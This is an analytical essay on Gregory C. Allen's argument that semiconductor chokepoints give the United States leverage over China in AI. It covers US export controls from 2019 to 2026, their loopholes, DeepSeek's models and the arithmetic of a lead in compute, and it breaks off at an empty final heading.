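# Gregory C. Allen's case for semiconductor chokepoints in US–China AI competition

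## How Allen came to see chips as the centre of AI competition

Gregory C. Allen is an American policy analyst who argues that advanced computer chips and the machines that make them give the United States its greatest leverage over China in artificial intelligence. The leverage comes from chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that few firms or countries can perform. Whoever controls one can cut others off. The US government has acted on a similar view since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In 2023 The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, called Allen one of Washington's most influential analysts of those controls. He had held a different view in early 2019, when he expected China to do well in AI chips and advised Washington to put its own competitiveness first.

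Early in his career, Allen worked in corporate strategy in industries including semiconductors and robotics. He was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, until the Pentagon hired him in September 2019 for its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office for spreading AI through the US military. He became the office's director of strategy and policy and took part in talks on AI with the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army. In April 2022 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, and a year later he became director of its new Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (CSIS, 2023). Aalok Mehta succeeded him in November 2025. Allen stayed on as senior adviser until the spring of 2026, when he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy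 Podcast*. According to *Mr. Gregory Allen*, his speaker profile for the chip-industry trade fair SEMICON Taiwan, he is founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

### The supply chain behind an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that does the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. No country makes the best ones alone. *The Geopolitics of the AI-relevant Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024) describes a global chain with many bottlenecks.

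Making a chip begins with design software, known as electronic design automation. Engineers rely on it to lay out the H100's 80 billion transistors. Most of this software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned business that grew out of an American one. The chips are also designed mainly by American firms. Nvidia is the leader, and Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres. In China, Huawei designs AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon.

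A factory then needs equipment to make chips from the design. Allen listed the main types for The Wire China: lithography machines, which print the pattern onto a wafer with light; deposition machines, which add thin layers of material; etching machines, which cut material away; and inspection tools, which look for faults. American, Japanese and Dutch companies sell most of the advanced models. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China has never been able to buy. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes.

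Most chip designers own no factories and send their layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's AI chips and most of the world's other advanced processors, while China's leading foundry is SMIC. The industry ranks foundries by node, a generation of technology labelled in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. A foundry that reaches a node also needs a good yield, meaning that a high share of the chips on each wafer work as designed.

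AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle much of the time. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Data centres use thousands of the finished chips for training (creating a model) and inference (running the model for users). In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony of December 2025, Allen wrote that the largest cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 AI chips and that the market price of a leading chip was $25,000 to $60,000. On those figures, the chips alone would cost $5 billion to $12 billion.

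Washington intervenes in this chain mostly through export licences, which permit a particular sale to a particular buyer. The Commerce Department can grant a licence, attach conditions or refuse it. Whether a seller needs one depends on the product, the destination and the customer. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Commerce can therefore forbid a Taiwanese foundry to serve a Chinese customer if the foundry uses American machines, as every advanced foundry does. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that much of the "chip war" is fought through law of this sort.

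Export licences have gaps. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called them practically irrelevant for firms on the Entity List, since such firms can buy through shell companies. Rules on shipping chips also do not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in someone else's data centre. The Commerce Department acted against such renting only in November 2026, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

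### What Allen brought back from China

In the second half of 2018, Allen went to China four times for AI conferences. He met Foreign Ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank experts and company executives. CNAS published his findings in February 2019 as *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, in which he listed sixteen judgments and warned that any generalisation about so large a leadership was bound to oversimplify.

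The people Allen met regarded China as one of two "giants" in AI, equal or nearly equal to the United States. The weaknesses they mentioned most were in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. Allen wrote that, military applications aside, the semiconductor industry was the likely future focus of national competition over AI. He credited the idea to Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT and had published it in 2018.

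Allen's argument starts from data, which had until then given AI companies much of their edge, but which he thought was limited in two ways. Training data is mostly useful for one application, so even a large set of medical records doesn't help train a driverless car. And in some fields developers can generate data by simulation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and became far stronger than a predecessor that had studied human games. Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, drove 2.5 billion simulated miles in a year, compared with 3 million on real roads. Simulation takes a great deal of computing power, and so does training on very large data sets. For a growing range of work, performance was therefore limited by compute, the computing power available to train and run models, which depended on chips. Nvidia designed most of the world's graphics processors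 (GPUs), the usual chip for AI, and TSMC manufactured them, while China had no major designer or maker of advanced GPUs.

The ZTE case had just shown how badly that kind of dependence could hurt a company. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to breaking US sanctions on Iran and to pay $892 million. In April 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE could not replace its American chips, and within weeks it had stopped its main operations. Allen wrote in his CNAS report that it had gone from profitability to "imminent bankruptcy". President Trump then relented, and Commerce lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to a further $1 billion penalty.

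The episode showed Washington that a Commerce Department order could halt a large Chinese technology company. Chinese leaders took it as a warning and pushed harder for self-reliance. That November, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior leaders that China had to avoid "repeating this disaster". Allen pointed out that the dependence was lopsided. China assembled nearly 85 percent of the world's mobile phones, but Samsung and Apple's suppliers were already moving some of that work to Vietnam and India, while ZTE had no similar alternative for its chips.

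The ZTE ban is weak evidence about AI, though, because it covered every American part, applied to one company and lasted three months. It is much harder to tell whether a government can hold back a whole country's AI by withholding one class of chip, and in 2019 Allen did not suggest that a government should try.

### A forecast of Chinese strength

Allen's prediction fits awkwardly with his later work. He wrote that China's prospects in AI chips were "strong", and probably better than in semiconductors generally, because AI chips could be specialised. A GPU is fairly general-purpose, while a chip built only for AI can leave out whatever AI does not need. His main example was Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which was made at 28 nm, an old node that was widely available in China. Google still claimed that it ran AI workloads 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs, with 30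 to 80 times the power efficiency. If that held generally, a Chinese firm could design a competitive AI chip and have it made in China without the newest manufacturing equipment. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei had all set up AI chip divisions, and the start-ups Horizon Robotics and Cambricon had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

The TPU example did not support so strong a conclusion. The first version could only do inference; the second generation added training. The Nvidia GPU in Google's comparison was also a 28 nm chip, so Google had measured how much specialisation helps at a given node, not how a specialised chip on an old node would perform against one on a new node. The latter comparison became the important one once Nvidia began building AI circuits into its own GPUs in 2017.

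Allen expected Chinese firms to narrow the gap with foreign firms in many parts of the chip market over the following five years. China's first national chip fund had invested about $20 billion, and a second would reportedly invest more than twice that. The top Chinese chip designers were already at the state of the art. Manufacturing was further behind, with SMIC only then introducing 14 nm chips, which Intel and Samsung had introduced in 2014. Allen thought China was making significant progress on the two main barriers in manufacturing, limited access to the most advanced equipment and a shortage of skilled workers. China also had bargaining power as an equipment buyer, since forecasters expected its share of world purchases to rise from 11.8 percent in 2017 to 25.6 percent in 2019. European firms had recently signed deals to supply it with 7 nm equipment.

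So the CNAS report already contained the parts of Allen's later argument. In a footnote, he noted that no Chinese company could make the equipment for 7 nm chips, and that the top suppliers were all in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe. But he treated this as an obstacle that China was overcoming. He wrote that a major change in US policy to raise American competitiveness or a major economic crisis in China might upset his forecast, but he did not list a US campaign to deny China the equipment. He concluded that American leaders had more powerful tools for influencing their own country's competitiveness than China's, and "should prioritize accordingly".

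### Between 2019 and 2022

The Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, three months after Allen's report came out. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to Huawei, but TSMC could still make chips in Taiwan that Huawei had designed. The Commerce Department ended this in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made for Huawei with American equipment. EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the European Union's security research institute, describes the result as a ban on selling American and partner countries' technology to Huawei.

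Huawei had a lot to lose from the 2020 restrictions. In 2018, its Kirin 980 and Apple's processor were the only 7 nm smartphone processors in the world. In mid-2019 it launched a 7 nm AI chip, the first Ascend 910, while Nvidia did not sell a 7 nm AI chip until the A100 in 2020. TSMC made both of Huawei's chips. According to Allen's testimony, China had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to profit from the order when the restrictions temporarily cut it off from TSMC and left it unable to meet demand.

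The block on EUV machines dates from the same years. SMIC reportedly ordered one from ASML in April 2018, but the Dutch government, under pressure from the US administration, withheld the export licence and the machine never shipped. In 2019 Allen probably counted this order among the deals he took as a sign of Chinese progress, since his source was a May 2018 news story about a Chinese chipmaker buying a cutting-edge tool. If so, within about a year an American decision had removed one of his reasons for expecting the gap to close.

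Meanwhile the compute used for training grew enormously. Allen had already cited a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who found that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A single A100 running at its theoretical top speed would need about 32 years to do that. Developers finish in weeks by linking thousands of chips, and at that scale an older node is a serious handicap because the same work takes more chips and more electricity. The low-cost chips that Allen had in mind in 2019 suited many uses of AI, but not training the largest models.

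The dates and the examples Allen now chooses suggest that the events of 2019 and 2020 changed his mind, but he has not said so. In the 2023 interview he criticised the Trump-era controls, which he thought had frightened China into replacing American suppliers while much of the equipment got through anyway. In the testimony he judged them more favourably. He said that without the block on EUV and other advanced equipment, Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's leaders, and that the restrictions on Huawei had set back China's effort to end its dependence on American technology. He offers both as evidence that controls can work, and does not mention having once expected otherwise. When he told the senators where his views came from, he cited only his research at CSIS and his earlier professional experience, which includes his years at the Pentagon.

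By November 2022 American companies had designed more than 95 percent of the advanced AI chips in use in China, according to TIME (2022). That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 forecast of a strong Chinese AI chip industry, although Huawei's loss of access to TSMC makes it impossible to say how the forecast would have fared without US intervention. Allen's premise had not changed, and in both 2019 and 2025 he quoted a line from a 2018 Tsinghua University report, "No chip, no AI". In 2019 he used it to show how well the Chinese understood their opportunity. Before the Senate in 2025, he used it to introduce his claim that denying China advanced chips, and the means to make them, was the most significant move the United States had made in the AI race.

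## Allen's case: four chokepoints controlled together

In early September 2022, news broke that the US Commerce Department had written to Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD to stop them selling their best AI chips to China. Many critics thought the order would backfire. They argued that Chinese chip designers had few customers because Nvidia's chips performed better, and that without customers they could not earn enough to catch up. The order would now give them Nvidia's customers. The critics expected this to hurt Chinese data centres in the short term but strengthen the country's chip designers.

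Allen accepted this reasoning in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published on 11 October 2022. Part of Nvidia's hold on the Chinese market came from CUDA, its software platform, which makes it much easier to write programs that do many calculations at once. A company that drops Nvidia has to solve many hard software problems that CUDA already solves, so few leave by choice. A ban would force China's AI companies to leave together. If they developed a replacement for CUDA together, it might one day take sales from Nvidia in other countries too.

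The rules the Biden administration issued on 7 October covered four chokepoints: AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components of that equipment. Allen wrote that a ban on chip sales would make no sense on its own. It creates an opening for Chinese rivals, and the other three controls are meant to keep them from using it.

### How each control closes an escape route

According to Allen, the ban on AI chips covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-transfer condition exempted powerful chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles, but covered those that data centres link together to train large models. Sellers could apply for a licence, but Commerce would presume denial, which made the rule a ban in practice.

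The ban covered every buyer in China, even an American company with a data centre there. Allen attributed this breadth to military-civil fusion, China's policy of making the best commercial technology available to its armed forces. In 2015 the Obama administration had tried a narrower ban, stopping Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. The university bought them through shell companies and kept using them to build some of the world's leading supercomputers. Allen concluded that Washington could not keep chips from China's military without also keeping them from Chinese industry. The Xeon case is good evidence that a ban on named buyers can be evaded, but weaker evidence that a countrywide ban will hold, since a shell company can also buy from outside China.

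With Nvidia out of the market, a Chinese firm could design a rival chip and pay TSMC to make it. The second control blocks this. Commerce already presumed it would deny licences to sell American design software to about 28 listed Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations, but they could pirate the software or keep using old copies. The foreign direct product rule makes piracy much less useful, because it covers chips designed with American software as well as chips made on American machines. A foundry that breaks the rule risks losing its supply of American equipment. The October rules barred foundries abroad from making high-end AI or supercomputing chips for any Chinese designer, and from making any chips for Chinese designers on the Entity List. Washington had used the same method against Huawei in 2020.

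That left an all-Chinese route, in which a firm would design its chip with pirated software and have it made in China on older machines. Allen thought this was close to what Huawei was planning. The third control therefore restricted chipmaking equipment, with a separate limit for each type of chip:

- For logic chips, which do the processing, the limit was any process that uses FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin. In practice this meant nearly everything at 16 nm or below.
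- For DRAM, a computer's working memory, it was 18 nm or below.
- For NAND, the memory that stores files, it was 128 layers or more.

Chinese factories that had already passed these limits also lost access to older and more general American tools. They lost American help too, which matters because equipment makers often keep engineers at a customer's factory to repair and adjust the machines. Washington had traditionally tried to keep China about two nodes behind, but in Allen's reading it now wanted to push Chinese factories back below the level they had reached.

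He underestimated that level. In the October report he wrote that SMIC had achieved mass production at 14 nm only in 2022. A year later, in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, he put SMIC's first commercial 14 nm production in 2019 and wrote that it was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022. The equipment control was therefore an attempt to take away an ability SMIC already had, which is much harder than preventing SMIC from gaining it.

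China's last way around the controls was to build chipmaking equipment itself. The fourth control blocked exports of American components for that purpose. Allen considered equipment the most durable of America's advantages and thought Chinese firms would be starting from scratch without American parts.

In CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023), Allen explained why the combination was much harder to overcome than any single control. Previously, a Chinese company could improve its etching machines while Chinese factories bought their lithography machines abroad. Under the new rules, a good Chinese etching machine is almost useless for advanced chips until China also has every other machine on the production line. Chinese equipment makers would also struggle to get the customers and experience they needed to improve at older nodes, because foreign companies could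 still sell better machines there. This last point assumes that Chinese factories will buy the best machines available, but Allen reported in the same paper that Beijing was pressing them to buy Chinese.

### Why a fixed limit widens the gap

Washington had previously raised its performance limits every few years as technology advanced, but the Biden administration intended to keep them fixed. If the best chips double in performance every two years, the usual shorthand for Moore's Law, a chip at the limit that matches the world's best today will have half the performance of the best in two years and one thirty-second in ten. The control affects China little at first and much more later, which is why Allen was still writing in 2025 that the largest effects lay ahead.

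Allen pointed out in his 2023 Huawei paper that a limit on American chips also holds back Huawei's competitors, while Huawei does not have to obey it. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, had said that the company's chips had become 1,000 times better at training AI models in ten years, and that the move from 28 nm to 5 nm accounted for only a factor of 2.5. A Chinese chip made on an old node might therefore beat an American chip made on a new one if the limit on interconnect speed held the American chip back enough. Chinese companies would then buy Chinese chips for ordinary commercial reasons. So a fixed limit on chips keeps China behind only as long as the equipment controls stop Chinese foundries from making better ones.

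### What Allen described and what he endorsed

The best-known phrase in the October report is Allen's claim that the United States had begun "strangling with an intent to kill" large segments of China's technology industry. He inferred this from how the rules fitted together. Officials described the policy more mildly. Its stated purpose, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, was to keep China from making chips for uses that went against American security and foreign policy interests. That September, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said America needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

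Allen called the policy "astutely targeted", by which he meant that it was aimed at a limited set of Chinese companies and, unlike that year's sanctions on Russia, was not intended to cause a recession. Critics had complained that the United States was using up its leverage too early. Allen replied that it was using some of its leverage to keep the rest, since he believed that China would otherwise have caught up eventually. A reader can accept his description of the policy and still reject his verdict, for instance by doubting that the controls would hold.

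### The gaps he named at once

Allen listed his doubts about that in the same report. The chip ban depended on where a data centre was, regardless of who owned it. He imagined Chinese cloud companies buying 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of data centres abroad and smuggling the surplus home. In 2023 he noted that they didn't need to smuggle chips, because programmers in China could legally use a subsidiary's chips in India over the internet.

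Commerce was also slow to put companies on the Entity List, while a Chinese buyer could set up a new shell company in days or weeks. Commerce had not yet listed Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, although its customers included firms that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military. The rules also did little about older chips, at 28 nm and above, which are still used in cars, washing machines and aircraft. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had grown from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, nearly all of it in older chips. Allen worried that China might acquire a chokepoint of its own.

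America's allies were a bigger problem. Washington had consulted them but acted alone. Taiwan had indicated that its companies would comply. Europe, Japan and South Korea had made no such commitment, and all of them had companies that could sell China some of what American firms no longer could.

Allen thought perhaps the most important gap was at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The controls had made evasion far more profitable, but Congress was not giving BIS much more money to stop it.

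### Revisions from 2023 to 2025

He put a figure on that shortfall in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his April 2023 testimony to a congressional commission on China. He said BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that their databases routinely crashed. He and his CSIS colleagues recommended another $44.6 million a year: $25 million for better technology and the staff to use it, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions, and $1.2 million for secure offices. He also said some controls were easier to enforce than others. Chipmaking machines are hard to smuggle because they are huge and need constant support from the seller, he said, while China was evading the ban on AI chips most flagrantly.

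The testimony added a fifth element to the original four, which was to stop China from replacing American technology with technology from American allies. Japan and the Netherlands had just agreed to restrict exports of their own equipment, but Japan's rules did not take effect until July 2023 and the Dutch rules until September, and Dutch companies could finish deliveries that already had licences until January 2024. China used the delay to buy more chipmaking equipment. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from Japan and the Netherlands.

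The allies' rules were also easier to get around than the American ones. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, or of the American ban on citizens helping Chinese chipmakers. When Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese suppliers moved some production to their Korean subsidiaries. Allen feared that equipment makers would do the same to supply China, and industry sources told him that South Korean firms were already supplying spare parts and training Chinese staff.

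In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) compared each ally's powers to control listed goods, particular users, particular uses and services, and found key gaps between the American and allied regimes. Washington could in principle apply its own rules to allied companies, but it has exempted key allies from its extraterritorial equipment controls. McGuire (2025) urged Congress that November to suspend the exemptions until the allies adopted matching rules. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the three countries still run their controls separately, and the MATCH Act, a bill to align them, has not completed a floor vote.

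China had begun to retaliate. In the 2023 paper on its strategy, Allen wrote that Beijing was delaying or blocking almost every merger that involved an American chip company. It had also opened a cybersecurity review of the American memory maker Micron, which put $3.3 billion of annual sales at risk. He thought the retaliation was mainly meant to deter Washington and its allies from going further. Micron's losses would also benefit South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, giving Seoul a reason to stay out of the controls.

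Allen was less worried about rare earths, the metals whose mining and refining China dominates. Beijing seemed to have decided that cutting off exports would do China more harm than good, and other countries could build mines and refineries far more easily than China could learn to make advanced chipmaking equipment. The comparison is plausible, but new mines take years to open, and China can do a lot of damage in the meantime. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths in response to American tariffs.

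Allen's harshest criticism of American policy came in his 2023 Huawei paper, after Huawei launched a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. He blamed much of this on how Commerce wrote its rules. In 2020, Commerce said it would presume denial of licence applications only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Hardly any machine fits that description, because a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its 14 nm equipment at the next node. Exporters pointed this out in their applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 Commerce approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. The October 2022 rules were stricter, but many of them still depended on what the seller knew about the buyer's plans, so a factory that falsely claimed to be making 28 nm chips might still get its machines.

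Allen concluded that the United States had incurred essentially all the downsides of an aggressive policy without getting all the benefits. He wanted tighter controls, applied to all of China without advance notice and together with US allies. That follows if loopholes caused the failure. But by then Washington had left loopholes in several rounds of controls under two presidents, and one could just as reasonably conclude that it would keep leaving them.

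Later rules moved in the direction he wanted. In October 2023 Commerce extended the controls to many more chips and machines, including the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had been selling to China under the original limits. In December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment to all of China. For advanced chips, the Foundry Rule of January 2025 replaced checks on suspicious customers with a list of approved ones. But the plan for the memory controls leaked four months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. Allen compared this to a government that debates whether to launch a surprise attack and compromises by "attacking without the surprise".

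By the time he testified to the Senate in December 2025, Allen had come to regard the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment as the most important of all. American equipment makers had long complained of lost sales, but he thought the controls had probably changed what China bought without much reducing total demand for machines. China bought more equipment for older chips, while the advanced machines it would have bought went to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other places. He based this partly on a remark by ASML's chief financial officer that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for chips, and that it makes no difference to the company which country makes them. This is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but it is less reassuring for an American company that loses a Chinese customer to a Japanese or Korean competitor.

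### Two conditions for success

On 7 March 2025, CSIS published Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released models roughly as good as the best American ones of mid-2024. Allen still thought export controls could play a critical part in keeping the United States ahead if Washington prevented both large-scale smuggling of AI chips and the emergence of a viable alternative from Huawei and SMIC to the chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes.

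The original ban on chip sales was meant to achieve the first condition, and the controls on software, equipment and components were meant to achieve the second. Both have to hold, because a Chinese company could meet its needs with either enough smuggled Nvidia chips or good enough Huawei chips.

Allen expected both to be exceedingly difficult, and wrote that export controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. This is much more modest than the goal he had attributed to the Biden administration in 2023, which was to keep China, as far as possible, from ever again reaching certain levels of chip technology. He now thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead in AI of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls.

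## Does denying China chips hold back its AI?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it trained on chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China. It put the cost of V3's final training at $5.576 million. If that was all it took, Allen's premise that compute decides who leads in AI looked doubtful.

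### The critics' case

Many commentators concluded that a lab can make up for missing chips with better engineering. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, went further and argued that the shortage had led to the better engineering. Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS quotes her calling China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the restrictions, which had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". A company that cannot buy more chips has to get more out of each one, and it keeps the techniques it develops.

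Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, are stronger evidence for the critics' case than the $5.576 million figure. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1. The American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶, almost 90 times as many, to train Grok 3, which came out a month later. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The compute estimate for Grok 3 is uncertain, and other American labs did better than xAI. But even if that estimate were three times too high, xAI would have used about 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek for about the same score.

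### What the $5.576 million covers

V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour, for a total of about $5.6 million. The total leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later work on R1, and the cost of running the models for users. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen objected to comparing this figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American firms spend on developing a model. He did not accuse DeepSeek of deception, since its paper was clear about what it had counted.

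DeepSeek was also well resourced. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had that many. The consultancy SemiAnalysis later estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, including at least 10,000 H800s. With 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek could have finished the V3 run in about twelve days.

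The H800 was legal because the 2022 rules banned only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia could keep the processing power and slow the connections. It turned A100s into a legal version, the A800, by blowing fuses on finished chips, and it made the H800 with minor changes to the H100. US officials had expected a new chip for China to take years, and thought Chinese buyers would have to make do with the V100 from 2017. According to Allen's sources, the Biden administration understood its mistake by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China that year, though not all were of AI chips.

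V3 is therefore a poor test of what happens when China cannot get good chips, because China could get them for a year. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on banned H100s, which would make it an even worse test. But the analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's techniques are suited to chips with slow connections. This is good evidence that the company used H800s. It also lends Zhang some support, since the American limit evidently shaped what DeepSeek worked on.

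### Allen's replies

Allen accepts that much, but he denies that the controls created the drive for efficiency, because every leading lab already had a strong financial reason to pursue it. High-Flyer had worked obsessively on efficient computing for its trading business before the controls existed. Better algorithms were already reducing the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, and DeepSeek's results were in line with that trend. This answers Zhang's strongest claim, but the controls may still have steered Chinese researchers towards the techniques that made restricted chips most useful.

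He also argues that efficiency helps whoever has more chips. DeepSeek described nearly all its methods in public papers, so American labs could apply them in much larger data centres. Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, said companies put such savings into training smarter models and end up spending more. But an American lab benefits only if it uses its extra compute well, and the comparison between Grok 3 and R1 suggests some did not.

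Allen expected DeepSeek's success to increase demand for chips, while many investors expected it to reduce demand. He cited Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it. Events soon supported him. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than in 2024. The price of renting an H100 from Amazon rose, and OpenAI limited use of its GPT-4.5 model because it was short of chips. Compute remained valuable, though this alone does not show that the biggest buyer ends up with the best models.

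Allen also argues that a chip China is not allowed to buy goes to another buyer, usually an American one, because Nvidia had more customers than chips from 2022 onwards. If American firms have 60 chips and Chinese firms have 20, the ratio is three to one. Moving ten of China's chips to American firms would raise it to seven to one, while removing those ten altogether would raise it to six to one. The diverted chips therefore help the United States, but most of the change in the ratio comes from China's loss. The argument also depends on the shortage lasting and on the other buyer not renting the chips to a Chinese company.

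Allen's strongest evidence comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which Allen attributes to the H800's slower connections. Critics can reply that Liang said this before V3 and R1 came out, and that DeepSeek then succeeded despite the bans. But after R1's release, DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, while Allen thought it far more likely that it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

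Allen argues that China's progress should be compared with how far it would have got without any controls. He thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead, since before the controls its leading firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened, and a supporter of the controls could make the same argument however small the American lead became.

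### How much time a lead in compute buys

Allen estimated the pace of AI progress from two of Epoch AI's growth rates. Computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year, and better algorithms and model designs were tripling the efficiency of that compute each year. Together, these rates give 13.8-fold annual growth, or about 36,000-fold (13.8⁴) over the four years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. Moore's Law alone would give a factor of four. Allen described the result as AI performance and called the estimate highly oversimplified. The 36,000 figure is better understood as effective compute, meaning how much training a lab can do once its better methods are counted, because a model with 36,000 times the effective compute will not score 36,000 times higher on any test.

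The same rates can show roughly how much time an advantage in compute is worth. This is an illustration and not a calculation that Allen made. Suppose American and Chinese labs have equally good algorithms, but the Americans have k times as much compute. The Chinese labs then have the effective compute that the Americans had some years earlier, and the lag in years is

ln(k) / ln(13.8)

A tenfold gap in compute gives a lag of 0.9 years, and a hundredfold gap gives 1.75 years. Each doubling of the gap adds only about three months. The United States would need about 190 times as much compute as China to lead by two years. Allen's ceiling of "a year or two" therefore fits his own growth rates quite well.

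The formula does not support the hope that controls will leave China far behind, because when progress is rapid, even a large hardware advantage amounts to only a short lead in time. A lag of a few months is therefore compatible with a severe chip shortage. But the formula assumes that both sides use their compute equally well, which is often false. By this formula, R1 should have been about 1.7 years behind Grok 3, but the two models were level.

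### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a harder problem for Allen's case because it lets a lab benefit from compute it never had. American labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. If a Chinese lab distills an American model, it gets much of the result of research that the American company mostly paid for.

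OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this. Allen found the evidence "quite strong", because DeepSeek's early models often answered that they were ChatGPT when users asked. That seems too confident, since the internet contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing and a model could learn to give that answer from ordinary web pages.

Still, Allen took the threat seriously. His worst case was that AI might turn out like the drug industry, where a new medicine costs about $2.4 billion to develop and very little to copy. Drug companies can recover their costs because patents keep copies off the market for years. AI companies have no comparable protection in China, and he doubted that Chinese courts would help them.

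He answered that the advantage in AI may be moving from "a secret that one keeps", the model, to "an asset that one controls", the data centre. A company with a copied model still needs chips to run it for millions of users or to use more computation on each question. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the purpose of the controls. They would limit how much China can use good AI but do much less to stop China from having it.

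### The gap in late 2026

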